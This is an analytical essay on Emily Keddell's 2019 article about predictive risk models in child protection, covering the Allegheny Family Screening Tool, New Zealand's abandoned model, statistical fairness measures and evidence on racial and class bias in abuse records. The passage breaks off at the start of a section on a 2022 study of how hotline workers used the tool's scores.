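# Emily Keddell's "Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection" (2019)

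## What the paper argues, and the tools it is about

Emily Keddell's *Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection* (2019) is a journal article about predictive risk models, which some child protection agencies use to score families. These statistical models use linked administrative records to estimate how likely a child is to have some recorded outcome, such as removal from home. Keddell argues that no test of statistical fairness can show such a model to be just, because the records show which families the authorities noticed, not how much abuse there is. Agencies that rely on these models will tend to intervene in poor and minority families more often than real differences in abuse would warrant, and to overlook children at risk in other families.

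Keddell is a professor of social work at the University of Otago in Dunedin, New Zealand, where she has taught since 2005. Her university profile lists practice experience in child protection, residential work with children, and family support. The article was published on 8 October 2019 in the journal *Social Sciences*, in a special issue on critical debates in child protection. It contains no new data. Keddell argues from other people's studies, so much of her argument depends on whether those studies support the claims she bases on them.

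Keddell had been working towards this argument for some years. In 2015 she asked in *Critical Social Policy* whether predictive modelling was a way to prevent child abuse or a "neo-liberal tool". A post on Re-Imagining Social Work, a blog whose collective she helped to found, described the underlying worry as "visibility bias". Families who live on benefits, or whose children attend schools in poor areas with a social worker on site, are seen more often by people likely to report them. According to the post, poverty does raise the risk of abuse, but reports probably overstate by how much. Keddell (2016), in *Substantiation Decision-Making and Risk Prediction in Child Protection Systems*, then examined substantiation, an agency's official finding that abuse or neglect took place. New Zealand's modellers had proposed to predict this outcome.

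### From a phone call to a court order

Allegheny County, the part of Pennsylvania around Pittsburgh, has published more than most places about how it handles reports and how its model fits in. A report begins when a teacher, a neighbour or someone else contacts a hotline. State law divides reports into two classes, which the county's Department of Human Services distinguishes by what the caller alleges (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). "Child protective services" reports allege abuse or severe neglect, and staff must begin investigating them within 24 hours. "General protective services" reports concern a risk of harm, and hotline staff can choose whether to screen them in, which means that the agency investigates, or screen them out, which closes them without an investigation. Sometimes staff send someone to see the child before deciding.

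The second class is much larger. In *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), the department reported that the mandatory class made up 17% of all reports in 2015. Staff screened out 52% of the 116,436 discretionary referrals between April 2010 and May 2016.

Once staff screen a report in, an investigator examines the family's circumstances and the agency decides whether to open a case. For the more serious class of reports, the investigation also ends in a finding on whether abuse occurred. If the finding is that it did, the perpetrator's name can be placed on a state register. Removing a child from the home is the last step and requires a judge's order. Among children named in referrals between 2010 and 2014, about 9% were living in an out-of-home placement at some point in the next two years. The rate was 13% for children whom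 staff had screened in and 5% for those they had screened out.

The model's score comes in early, at the hotline, and affects only the discretionary reports. New Zealand's procedure is similar. A social worker at Oranga Tamariki, the national child protection ministry, makes an initial assessment of each "report of concern" based on the caller's information, a chronology of the family's history and enquiries with other services. The worker then decides how, and how quickly, the ministry should respond.

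### Checklists and predictive models

Agencies used numbers at this stage long before anyone proposed machine learning. For some thirty years social workers have filled in actuarial tools, forms that list known risk factors and attach a fixed weight to each answer. Keddell rightly calls these simple algorithms. About two thirds of US states use a version of Structured Decision Making, one family of these tools. Critics complain that the forms narrow professional discretion and leave out how parents and children see their own situation. They also point out that the listed risk factors are neither necessary nor sufficient for abuse. Keddell acknowledges, however, that according to reviews most actuarial tools are more accurate than unaided judgement.

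A predictive risk model uses software to pull a family's records from linked databases, so nobody has to fill in a form. A fitting procedure has already selected and weighted the items of data by how well they predicted the outcome in past cases. Allegheny's developers started from nearly 77,000 referrals and some 800 items, far more items than a checklist could hold.

Supporters argue mainly from conditions at the hotline, where staff have little time and little information. Allegheny's screeners make more than 80 decisions a day. Before the model, they could already look up a family's history in the county's data, but they could not read it all and weighed it inconsistently. A father's recent involvement with the criminal courts might count heavily in one child's case and go unmentioned in another's. According to an April 2024 research summary from Allegheny County DHS, screeners in the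 years before the model investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and closed one in four of the highest-risk ones. Supporters argue that a quick score helps an agency send its limited number of investigators to the children who most need them.

The summary also cites a comparison from California. Researchers took the 7% of children whom a predictive model ranked as riskiest and an equally large group whom the Structured Decision Making form ranked as riskiest. In the model's group, 74.9% went into foster care and 33.0% had a substantiated allegation, compared with 50.3% and 12.8% in the form's group. These large gaps are evidence against the view that the old checklists were good enough. But every outcome in the comparison was a later action by the agency or a court, so the result shows that the model predicts the system's decisions better than the form does. Supporters need a further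 inference to conclude that it also predicts abuse better, and Keddell disputes that inference.

### New Zealand's abandoned model

New Zealand tried the idea before Allegheny did, and for a different purpose. The National Party government of the time favoured "social investment", meaning targeted spending now to reduce the state's later costs, and it had a research database that linked records across government. Its White Paper for Vulnerable Children (2012) disclosed that the Ministry of Social Development had commissioned a prototype from the University of Auckland, where Rhema Vaithianathan led the work. The University of Auckland's *Vulnerable Children* describes a model that would estimate a child's chance of a substantiated finding of abuse or neglect by age five, each time the child's family started a spell on a main welfare benefit. The core version covered children under two. Nationally,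 5.4% of children had such a finding by age five.

The plan was to offer high-scoring families preventive services such as home visits. Keddell acknowledges that an offer of voluntary help has different consequences from an investigation, so an error rate that is tolerable for offering help may not be tolerable for deciding whom to investigate.

The government moved in stages because, by its own account (Social Wellbeing Agency's *Predictive modelling*), the method looked promising but was untried in this field and ethically risky. A feasibility study followed in 2013, along with an ethical review by the philosopher Tim Dare, who raised concerns about privacy, stigma and the number of wrongly flagged families but thought the problems manageable. Officials then proposed to score newborns and later compare the scores with what happened to them. The study would have covered 60,000 babies, according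 to *MSD trials Predictive Risk Modelling*, a notice from New Zealand's family violence clearinghouse (NZFVC).

Anne Tolley became minister in late 2014, and the briefing on the model was the first official advice she received in the post, according to ANZSOG's *Governing by Algorithm* (2022), a teaching case for public servants. She stopped the study within weeks. The public learned of it only in July 2015, when the press reported her reaction, "These are children not lab rats". She objected that officials would identify high-risk babies and then do nothing. In *Three Roads to Rome*, a comparison of three countries that Keddell co-wrote, Jørgensen, Webb and colleagues (2021) reply that no child would have missed a service because of the study. They also suspect a political motive, since scoring every newborn would have extended state scrutiny to the homes of her party's middle-class voters.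 This is conjecture, though Tolley also said she disliked the thought of officials with clipboards on people's doorsteps.

Research continued after the halt. A separate project examined whether a score could help social workers who were already dealing with a report. VINE's *Predictive risk modelling trialled for child protection intake decision-making* (2017) traces this project to a ministerial commission of 2014. In *Report of the Enhancing Intake Decision-Making Project*, Rea and Erasmus (2017) describe the trial at the National Contact Centre, which takes such reports for the whole country. This project did not produce a working tool either.

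As far as the ministry's documents show, this was still the position in 2026. When asked in May about its plans for artificial intelligence, Oranga Tamariki (2026) listed seven systems, including office assistants, security monitoring and a guide to its own policies. None scores children, although the ministry said it was looking into other initiatives. The list alone is not conclusive, because officials might not count an ordinary statistical model as AI. But Oranga Tamariki (2026) also named the Intake Decision Response Tool, which staff use to choose a response to a report, and the guidance in *Considerations when responding to information received* consists of prompts for the social worker's own enquiries.

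### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, put the New Zealand work to use. In 2014 it chose a team led by Vaithianathan, by then at Auckland University of Technology, and in August 2016 it launched the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST). Keddell's article mistakenly calls it the "Family Safety tool" and gives its score range as 0 to 20 instead of 1 to 20.

The first version predicted whether the child would be reported again and whether the child would be placed outside the home. A second version replaced it in December 2018, and the developers have since dropped the re-referral prediction. The model now estimates only the chance that a judge will order the child's removal within two years. The department explained that a high re-referral score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. That is a fair reason, and close to one of Keddell's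 own points, since whether someone reports a family again depends on who is watching it. Removal is rarer and requires a judge's approval, but it is still a decision by the child protection system.

The county has also changed how scores are used. Under the rules in force in April 2024, if a household with a child under 16 scores 18 to 20, the software shows a "high-risk protocol" alert instead of the number and selects "screen in" by default. If a household scores 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven, the software shows a "low-risk protocol" alert and selects "screen out" by default. Supervisors can override both defaults, and the department reports that they regularly do. In all other cases, the screener sees the number and weighs it with the rest of the information. Investigators and caseworkers never see the score.

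The tool remains in use. In late October 2026 the county's own page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, described it as an aid to current decisions. The page describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", whereas the department's technical account describes it as the likelihood of removal. Keddell's argument depends on the difference between those two descriptions.

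### Two senses of fairness

When developers call a model fair, they usually mean something they can calculate. For example, suppose a model scores 1,000 children and the agency flags the 100 with the highest scores as high risk.

| | Outcome later recorded | No outcome recorded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 875 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The example is invented, apart from the top row, which follows a New Zealand study in Keddell's article. In that study, a quarter of the children in the top tenth of scores went on to have the outcome. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged children who go on to have the outcome, here 25 out of 100, or 25%. The true positive rate is the share of children with the outcome whom the model flags, here 25 out of 50, or 50%. The false positive rate is the share of children without the outcome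 whom it flags, here 75 out of 950, or about 8%. The base rate is the share of the whole group with the outcome, here 5%.

Developers often publish a different figure, the area under the curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen child with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen child without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Keddell objects that this figure does not show how many flagged families are false alarms.

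Keddell's statistical sense of fairness has three parts. The first is accuracy by group, usually tested by predictive parity, which means an equal positive predictive value across groups. (She words it as equal "rates of true positives", which could be confused with the true positive rate. A model can be right about a quarter of the families it flags in each of two groups and still flag half the actual cases in one group and a fifth in the other.) The second is the sample frame, the set of people from whom the data come, which should match the population about whom the model makes predictions. The third is the feedback loop, in which developers use later recorded outcomes to correct or retrain the model.

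The sample frame matters because the table counts records. Suppose that 50 of the 875 children in the unflagged, no-outcome cell had suffered abuse that nobody reported, and that all 50 recorded cases were genuine. The table would not change, and the recorded base rate would still be 5%. But the true rate of abuse would be 10%, and the model would have flagged a quarter of the abused children rather than half.

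Keddell's social sense of fairness is about rights. Families have a right not to face discrimination and a right to due process, which she takes to include being judged on their own conduct rather than their resemblance to a statistical group. Any intrusion should be proportionate to the harm or the risk of it. A fair tool must also not reproduce or worsen inequalities of race, class or gender. She treats the two senses of fairness as connected, since each of the 75 false positives in the table is an arithmetical error that may also mean a family is investigated without cause.

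In Keddell's own country, the inequalities are already wide. Aroturuki Tamariki's *One quarter of young Māori with reports of concern about their safety* (2026), a release from New Zealand's children's monitor, puts Māori at 27% of young people, 57% of reports of concern and 68% of children in care. That is roughly three and a half times as many reports per head as for other children. The figures don't show how much of the gap reflects need and how much reflects who gets noticed, and a model trained on such records cannot separate the two.

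Keddell's June 2026 encyclopedia entry, *Predictive risk decision-making tools in child welfare*, repeats the main criticisms from 2019: the data do not reflect how much abuse occurs, false positives are high, feedback can distort the predictions, and decisions rest on similarity to a group. She is more definite about remedies than in 2019. She suggests "design justice", which involves the people a tool will affect in designing it, and using the tool only with the family's consent. She thinks even these can only partly fix the problem. Consent would be hard to obtain for a tool like Allegheny's, which produces its score while the screener is still deciding whether the family should be investigated.

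## Why records of abuse are not a measure of abuse

Keddell's case against statistical fairness tests rests on five premises, though she does not number them:

1. A model learns to predict whatever outcome its records contain.
2. Those records miss much of the abuse that happens.
3. They miss it unevenly, by race and by class.
4. The decisions that produce the records depend partly on things other than the child's situation.
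5. Later records cannot correct the error, because nobody sees unreported abuse and agencies seldom learn what became of children whose cases they screened out.

If all five premises are true, a model can do well on every published measure and still send investigators to the wrong families. The charge of injustice depends on the premise about race and class, which is the hardest to establish.

### What a model learns

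Modellers themselves accept that a model learns to predict the recorded outcome. The New Zealand ministry's report, *The feasibility of using predictive risk modelling to identify new-born children* (2014), acknowledged that nobody could assess its models' true accuracy "because much of the abuse and neglect that occurs goes undetected".

This concession also affects the critics' figures. The ministry found that 2,163 (69%) of the 3,114 children born in 2007 with scores in the top 5% had no substantiated finding by age five. Keddell treats such figures as evidence that the tools mostly raise false alarms. But if the records miss much abuse, some of those 2,163 children were abused and nobody noticed. The ministry also expected the share with a finding to rise from 31% at age five to about 40% at age ten. Nobody knows the true share of false alarms, and it could be well below 69%.

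### How much the records miss

*Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection* compares two groups of New Zealanders to show that official records undercount abuse. Among children born in 1998, 10% had a substantiated finding. In the Dunedin study, which has followed one group of people since birth, researchers classed 10% as "definitely" abused and another 27% as "probably" abused. Keddell reasons that if only half of the probable cases were real, the true figure would be 23%, more than double the official one.

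This is weak evidence. The Dunedin participants were born in 1972 and 1973, a quarter of a century before the other group, so the gap could partly reflect changes in how parents treat children. The gap also depends entirely on the probable cases, since the share of definite cases is the same as the share with official findings.

Her American sources are better because they compare records and personal accounts for the same people. *Concordance Between Self-Reported Maltreatment and Court Records of Abuse or Neglect* (Swahn, Whitaker and colleagues, 2006) drew on interviews with 1,829 young people aged 10 to 18 who had just entered juvenile detention in Cook County, Illinois, between 1995 and 1998. Of those who reported any maltreatment, 16.6% had a court record of abuse or neglect. Even among those who said they had needed medical treatment as a result, only 25.1% had one. Many cases that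 an agency handles never reach a judge, so the agency's own files would probably include more of the maltreatment than court records do.

Self-reports don't measure abuse exactly either. *Childhood maltreatment and poor functional outcomes at the transition to adulthood* found that, in the E-Risk Study, reports informants gave during participants' childhoods agreed poorly with what participants later said about themselves. The kappa statistic never exceeded 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. So nobody can say exactly how much abuse the records miss, although there is no serious doubt that they miss a great deal.

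### Who gets into the records

Keddell acknowledges that an undercount would matter less if it were spread evenly. The recorded cases would then be a fair sample of all cases. But she objects that some families are much more likely than others to enter the sample frame.

Keddell's main evidence is the breakdown by race in the Cook County study. The last two columns of the table below show the risk that a model would assign to each group, relative to white youths, if it were trained on court records and if it were trained on self-reports.

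| Group | Self-reported abuse | Court record | Relative risk, court records | Relative risk, self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 86% | 12% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Hispanic | 79% | 7% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| African American | 83% | 19% | 1.6 | 1.0 |

If we ignore mistaken findings, the recorded rate of abuse in a group equals the true rate multiplied by the chance that the authorities record a true case. If self-reports are a fair guide to the true rate, that chance was about 23% for African American youths (19 divided by 83) and 14% for white youths (12 divided by 86). A model trained on the records would rate African American youths about 1.6 times as risky as white youths, although they reported slightly less abuse. Leaving race out of the model would not prevent this if other variables carried the same information. In New Zealand, the feasibility report found that including ethnicity improved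 performance only marginally.

Keddell's court-record percentages may refer only to the youths who reported abuse, which is how Swahn and colleagues calculated their overall 16.6%. If so, the ratio for the whole groups falls from 1.6 to about 1.5. Among youths who reported maltreatment, African Americans clearly had higher adjusted odds of a court record than whites, but how much higher is uncertain. The odds were 2.12 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.23 to 3.63.

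Detained youths are not representative of children in general. In each group, about four in five or more reported maltreatment, far above any plausible rate in the general population. Police and courts had also selected them, possibly by different standards for different races. If white youths had to be in more serious trouble before a judge detained them, the white detainees would have had unusually bad childhoods, and we could infer little about other children from similar rates of abuse among detainees. The study shows that records can be racially uneven where true rates appear similar, but its results cannot be used to calculate a correction for records in Pittsburgh or Auckland.

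The errors in abuse records also differ between minorities. The court records understated abuse most among Hispanic youths. *The Typology and Topography of Child Abuse and Neglect* describes a similar pattern in North American research, where African American and Native children are over-reported and Hispanic and Asian American children are under-reported. Keddell's phrase "poor and ethnic minority families" doesn't distinguish between these groups. A model trained on such records could lead agencies to intrude too much on one minority and overlook children in another.

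A family's history with the authorities also makes the records uneven. Detection bias means that officials notice and record the same conduct more often in some families than others. Cathy Widom, a psychologist in New York, explained in an interview with NICHD, the American child health institute, that families already known to officials may receive more services. People with a duty to report abuse then have more chances to see something worrying.

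Widom, Czaja and DuMont (2015), in *Intergenerational transmission of child abuse and neglect*, followed up 908 children whose abuse or neglect a court had confirmed between 1967 and 1971, and 667 children from the same neighbourhoods matched by age, sex, race and approximate social class. About forty years later, the researchers interviewed 649 of them, along with many of their children, and searched child protection records. Of those with a history of abuse or neglect, 21.4% had an official report for maltreating a child, compared with 11.7% of the comparison group. But the two groups of parents admitted to physical abuse at similar rates, 26.4% and 23.9%. Among parents who admitted maltreating their children in some way, 30.9% of those with a history had an official report, compared with 15.0% of the others.

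Officials therefore detected the known families about twice as often. Keddell writes that detection bias was "the greatest influence" on the apparent inheritance of abuse, but Widom and colleagues are more cautious. They also found real differences between the groups. Parents with a history were more likely to admit neglect on one of two scales (41.7% against 29.0%), and their children more often reported neglect and sexual abuse. Other research also supports the view that some of the link is real. *Umbrella synthesis of meta‐analyses on child maltreatment antecedents and interventions* ranks a parent's own history of being maltreated as the strongest known antecedent. The known families may also have neglected their children more severely, which would justify some of the extra reports. Because the study matched the groups by race and class, it cannot show that detection varies with either.

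The finding still matters a great deal for predictive models. In New Zealand, the three strongest predictors were a parent's childhood contact with child protection, siblings' contact with it, and time on benefits. All three are plausible signs of hardship, but also signs that officials have been watching the family.

### Decisions that vary with the place and the worker

Even if agencies heard about every case of abuse, the records would depend on what their staff decided. Keddell points to a New Zealand model, published by Wilson and colleagues in 2015, in which the local office handling the case was the fourth strongest predictor of a substantiated finding. (The 2019 article counts 15 predictors; Keddell's own 2016 article counts 13.) She argues that if offices differed only because local families had different needs, the office would not have remained a predictor once the model accounted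 for those needs. Her argument is suggestive, but the model had only administrative proxies for need, and the office may also reflect local hardship that they missed.

The raw rates varied. In 2014, staff in Canterbury substantiated 26% of the notifications they judged to need action, while staff in the Midlands region substantiated 50%. The figures had been almost the same four years earlier. Keddell reads this as a difference in thresholds, but two of her local examples suggest another explanation. People had notified the authorities about 11.3% of all children in Wairoa and 4.7% in Ōtara. Staff substantiated 18% of the notifications in Wairoa and 45.3% in Ōtara, so the share of all children with a substantiated notification was nearly the same, at 2.0% and 2.1%. Perhaps people in Wairoa reported minor worries more often.

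An English study by Bywaters and colleagues gives stronger support. They found that poor children in small neighbourhoods within wealthier areas had far more contact with child protection than equally poor children surrounded by other deprived neighbourhoods, a pattern they call an "inverse intervention law". A model trained on such records would score a child partly by the wealth of the surrounding area. The finding does not prove that the wealthier areas intervened too much, as they may have had the money to find abuse that poorer areas missed. Either way, the records do not measure abuse consistently across areas.

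The best evidence on class is an experiment by Enosh and Bayer-Topilsky (2014), which gave Israeli practitioners written cases that differed only in the level of risk, the family's ethnic group and its social position. Where the risk was ambiguous, practitioners recommended removing the child in 20.4% of the poorer families' cases and 3.3% of the better-off families' cases. Where the risk was high, the figures were 87% and 26%. Since the facts were otherwise the same, neither extra surveillance nor extra need can explain the gap. A Spanish study found no such bias among working caseworkers. However, students about to enter the profession did judge physical abuse more severe in poor families.

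Keddell's remaining argument here is less persuasive. Wilson and colleagues left health data out of their model because the data did not improve its accuracy. Since mental illness and substance abuse are known risk factors, Keddell suspects that the model was reproducing patterns of surveillance. The feasibility report, which tested what appear to be the same models, offers a simpler explanation. Health data made the markers for mental health and changes of address much more predictive on their own, but the benefit records already held some of the same information, so adding health data barely improved the full model.

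In the same test, the model was no more accurate with health data, but it flagged different people. The share of single parents in the top 3,000 fell from 87.7% to 78.6% and the Māori share from 69.2% to 66.1%, while the share with a parent known to child protection as a child rose from 57.2% to 69.8%. This result helps Keddell's case more, because two models can match the records equally well and still place the burden of being flagged on different families.

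### Why retraining does not help

Keddell argues that a feedback loop cannot gradually remove a model's errors in child protection, as it does in many other fields. If a screener closes a case with a low score and the abuse continues but nobody reports it again, the score will look correct in the new data. Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues, who studied the Allegheny tool, acknowledged that they could not observe placement outcomes for many of the children screened out.

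Intervention also distorts the feedback on whether scores were right. If a family scores high, receives help and does well, nobody can tell whether the score was wrong or the help worked. One record can also lead to another. New Zealand's system alerted staff when a woman who had previously had a child taken into care had a new baby. If they removed the baby at birth, that counted as a new substantiation, so the first finding appeared to predict the second when it had partly caused it. Keddell calls the cumulative effect "ratcheting". With more records of this kind, researchers can estimate the recorded rate more precisely, but they still can't tell how much of it is due to detection.

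Keddell's example of a failed model is a tool that Eckerd Connect and its for-profit partner, Mindshare Technology, supplied to Illinois. It estimated the chance that a child would be killed or severely injured within two years. According to *Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection*, which relies on 2017 reporting by the Chicago Tribune, the tool gave about 4,000 children a chance of 90% or more, but missed some children who did come to serious harm. If the scores were accurate, at least 3,600 of those 4,000 children would be expected to die or be severely injured. Illinois dropped the tool.

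One proposed remedy was to stop deleting unsubstantiated reports, which are those that investigators could not confirm. The technical reasoning was sound, because a model trained on few families whom investigators cleared will have trouble telling them apart from the others. But some states delete these records so that an old, unproven allegation does not count against a family the next time someone reports them. Keeping the records would therefore have improved the data but removed a legal protection, and the families most affected would have been those who are most often reported without good cause.

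The Illinois case shows a conflict between accuracy and rights. It is less useful as evidence about feedback loops, because the missing data were cases that the authorities had seen and then deleted. Restoring them might have fixed the absurd scores, but it would not have added any cases of unreported abuse. Keddell thinks only extreme surveillance of family homes could do that, and few people would accept it.

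### Consistent, and open to inspection

Supporters of predictive models have a good reply to the evidence on social workers' decisions, which is that a model is "inherently more consistent" than other methods (Cuccaro-Alamin et al., 2017). It gives two families with identical records the same score, whoever answers the phone. That is a considerable gain if practitioners treat poor and better-off families as differently as the Israeli ones did. Keddell accepts that human judgement has many of the same faults as models, including habits formed on an unrepresentative run of cases, but she answers that a score can be consistent and still be biased.

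She is right about that, but she undervalues another advantage of consistency, which is that anyone with access to a model can measure its skew. The feasibility report calculated that Māori children made up 69% of the 3,000 highest scorers, compared with 61% of children who had a finding by age two. The figures for children in families on benefits were 92% and 79%. The model thus exaggerated the imbalance already in the records. The ministry then showed that separate models for Māori and other children could bring the shares into line with almost no loss of accuracy, an adjustment nobody can make to a social worker's intuition. But the 61% was itself a share of recorded maltreatment, so the remedy would remove only the imbalance that the model had added.

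### Bias or need

The most serious objection to Keddell is that the racial gap in the records may reflect real differences in need. Poverty raises the risk of abuse, as she accepts, so abuse will probably differ by race wherever poverty does, even if nobody is prejudiced, but the records cannot show how large that difference is.

Researchers have tested reports of abuse for bias by comparing them with harms that come to light whoever the family is, such as deaths and injuries. If bias drives the reports, the racial gap in reports should be wider than the gap in these harms. Brett Drake, Melissa Jonson-Reid and colleagues made this comparison with national American data in 2011 and concluded that bias was not a large cause of the gap between Black and white children. Cram and colleagues (2015) then applied the method to Māori children. Keddell reports that the child protection figures and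 the other indicators did not always change together, and that the results could be interpreted in several ways.

The American result is strong evidence against the view that bias produces most of the gap. It does not rule out a smaller effect of bias, because infant deaths also depend on medical care and poverty. The same group can also be over-surveilled while real victims within it are missed. Mumpower (2010) compared American referrals with estimates of actual abuse and found that people more often reported Black children in cases that agencies did not substantiate, and also more often failed to report Black children who were being abused.

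Keddell also raises visibility bias, which would inflate the figures for poor families even if the system treated every reported family fairly. The dispute over race has little bearing on this argument about class.

### Hospital records as a check

Hospital records can be used to test the scores. Vaithianathan and colleagues (2018) compared New Zealand children's scores with their later hospital admissions and deaths, and found that high-scoring children suffered more physical harm. Keddell accepts that injuries are a more objective outcome than agency decisions, especially in countries with a national health service, where the data cover nearly everyone.

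The feasibility report supports the same conclusion. One of its models predicted substantiated physical abuse or hospital admission for maltreatment or for injuries that often indicate it, such as broken long bones in infants. The 3,000 highest scorers, just under 5% of the children, included 27% of those who had such an outcome by age five, more than five times the share expected by chance. A model that detected only official attention would be unlikely to do so well, although the outcome still included some agency findings. But only 3.9% of the 3,000 had the outcome, and the ministry decided it was too rare to be a workable target.

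So the scores carry information about serious harm, and Keddell's argument should allow for this more clearly. But hospital data miss much abuse. Physical and sexual abuse made up only 30% of New Zealand's substantiated findings in 2014, and most of the neglect and emotional abuse in the other 70% would never bring a child to a hospital. Poverty also raises the risk of ordinary accidents, so a score that mainly measured poverty would predict injuries too.

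Testing whether harm can be prevented requires a different design, such as the randomized trial that later counted hospital visits. To assess fairness between groups, it would be useful to compare children of different races who have the same score. If Black or Māori children were injured less often than white children at a given score, the model would be overstating their risk, which an average across all high-scoring children cannot show.

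## Equal accuracy and racial equality in Allegheny County

Predictive parity requires only that a model have the same positive predictive value (PPV) in every group. Even if the true positive rate (TPR) is also the same in every group, the false positive rates will usually differ.

The reason is an identity that Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017, before her work on the Allegheny tool. If p is a group's base rate and FPR its false positive rate, then:

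FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

The formula is only bookkeeping. In a group of N children, p × N have the outcome, and the model flags TPR × p × N of them. Each correct flag brings (1 − PPV) / PPV false ones with it. Dividing the false flags by the (1 − p) × N children without the outcome gives the false positive rate. So if two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Here is an invented example in which PPV and TPR are both 50%:

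| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With the outcome | 200 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 100 | 50 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 50 |
| False positive rate | 100 / 800 = 12.5% | 50 / 900 = 5.6% |

A child without the outcome is more than twice as likely to get a high-risk flag in group A as in group B. Developers could close that gap only by giving up equality of another kind, for example by setting a different threshold for each group. Keddell accepts that such trade-offs are inevitable, but she also objects that p is unknown in child protection.

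Suppose that abuse is equally common in the two groups, at 20%, but the authorities record every case in group A and only half the cases in group B. The table stays the same. If the model flags half of group B's unrecorded cases, as it does the recorded ones, those 50 children account for all 50 of the group's "wrong" flags. Every flag in group B is then correct and all the false alarms are in group A, even though the records show perfect predictive parity. The example is extreme, but a developer with only the records could not rule it out.

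### The 2019 evaluation

Keddell's evidence on how the Allegheny tool affected Black and white families comes from a study that the county commissioned from Stanford University. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) compared two groups of children who were the subject of discretionary reports: about 31,000 reported between January 2015 and July 2016, before the tool was introduced, and about 34,000 reported between December 2016 and May 2018. The study was quasi-experimental. The county had not assigned the tool at random, so the researchers adjusted for differences between the two periods.

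The county changed other things at the same time. It had required a home visit before a decision if a household included a child under seven, and it lowered that age to four. Hotline screeners, who had mostly gathered information for their supervisors, began to recommend decisions themselves. The evaluation therefore measures the combined effect of all the changes.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince counted a screen-in as accurate if the investigation led to further action, such as opening a case, or if someone reported the child again within 60 days. This measures the positive predictive value of the decisions staff made with the score available, not of the score itself. After adjustment, accuracy rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Keddell points out that the gain is small and that more than half of the screen-ins still count as false positives. She adds that accuracy rose from 39% to 46% for white children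 but stayed at 47% for Black children.

Her overall figures are adjusted, however, and her figures by race are raw averages. The evaluation gives both kinds for each group:

| | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate screen-ins, raw | 39.3% | 46.4% | 47.3% | 47.5% |
| Accurate screen-ins, adjusted | 43.0% | 49.5% | 45.5% | 45.4% |
| Screened in, raw | 43.7% | 42.9% | 53.1% | 50.3% |
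| Screened in, adjusted | 48.6% | 46.8% | 50.0% | 46.0% |

In the raw figures, the racial gap in accuracy shrank from eight percentage points to one, which brought staff close to predictive parity. In the adjusted figures, however, screen-ins of Black children were 2.5 points more accurate than those of white children before the tool, a difference that could easily be chance. Afterwards they were 4.1 points less accurate, a statistically significant difference, which means an investigation of a Black family had become less likely than a comparable investigation of a white family to lead to anything.

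Keddell is right that the benefit went to white children. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince estimated that staff made about 24 additional accurate screen-ins a month, almost all involving white children. For Black children, accuracy rose by about eight points when the county introduced the tool, then fell by about 0.6 points a month until the gain disappeared.

Keddell also objects that the test is circular. The county adopted the tool partly because human decisions may be biased, and the evaluation then tested the tool against a human decision to open a case. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services had already replied, in its *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), that investigators do not see the score, so their decisions are independent of it. Keddell knew this, but she answers that investigators still know that someone screened the family in.

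Investigators knew the same thing before the tool existed, so that answer can't easily explain a change between the two periods. It is a stronger objection to the accuracy levels within each period. If investigators open cases more readily against Black families, the records overstate the accuracy of decisions to screen them in during both periods, and predictive parity on this measure would hide a real inequality. New reports, the other half of the measure, are no more reliable. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services warned that if people report Black families more readily, even correct decisions to screen them out will look like mistakes.

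The county's reply may also be too simple. The appendix to the second evaluation, discussed below, describes a "one caseworker" arrangement, introduced along with the tool, in which workers who screened in referrals kept them to investigate. It also reports that the unit that makes home visits before a screening decision gained access to the score in about 2018. Some people who investigated families may therefore have known the families' scores, though the appendix does not give a number.

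### Screen-in rates by race

Keddell writes that an objective test of racial disparity would be the proportion of reported Black and white children whom staff screened in, but she wrongly says that the evaluation did not report it. The figures are in the table of average outcomes under the heading "workload", which may be why she missed them. The screen-in rate fell from 53.1% to 50.3% for Black children and from 43.7% to 42.9% for white children, so the raw gap narrowed from 9.4 percentage points to 7.4.

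The screen-in rate for Black children was already falling by 0.67 points a month before the tool and was flat afterwards, so it would be wrong to conclude that the tool reduced the disparity. The rate for white children had been falling by only 0.22 points a month, too little to distinguish from no trend. If both trends had continued, the gap would have narrowed by more than five points a year without the tool. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince write that the tool and its associated policies largely halted the decline, most noticeably for Black children. The average rate for Black children could therefore be lower than before the tool and still be higher than it would have been without it.

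But the old trend might not have lasted. A change in state law had widened the duty to report abuse, reports had increased, and staff were investigating a smaller share of them. That adjustment would presumably have ended at some point, but these data don't show when, or how large the gap would then have been.

The adjusted figures show almost no racial gap in either period, but they compare children in similar households, in areas with similar poverty and in the same band of risk scores. If the scores overstate the risk to Black children, as Keddell suspects, comparing children with similar scores hides the inequality she is worried about. The raw rates, on the other hand, don't account for any real difference in need.

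Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince caution that nobody knows the true rates of maltreatment, so a change in screen-ins "could represent either a widening or a narrowing of a disparity". Keddell says much the same, and adds that it would be just as bad to leave Black children unprotected. The report did include the number she thought was missing, but that number could not have shown what she wanted it to show, so correcting her mistake does little damage to her argument.

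### The tool without its users

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, separated the effect of the score from that of the people who use it. They examined decisions from the tool's first two years, observed and interviewed hotline staff, and asked what would have happened if the county had followed the score alone. The county has never had such a policy, but critics fear it might adopt one to save money.

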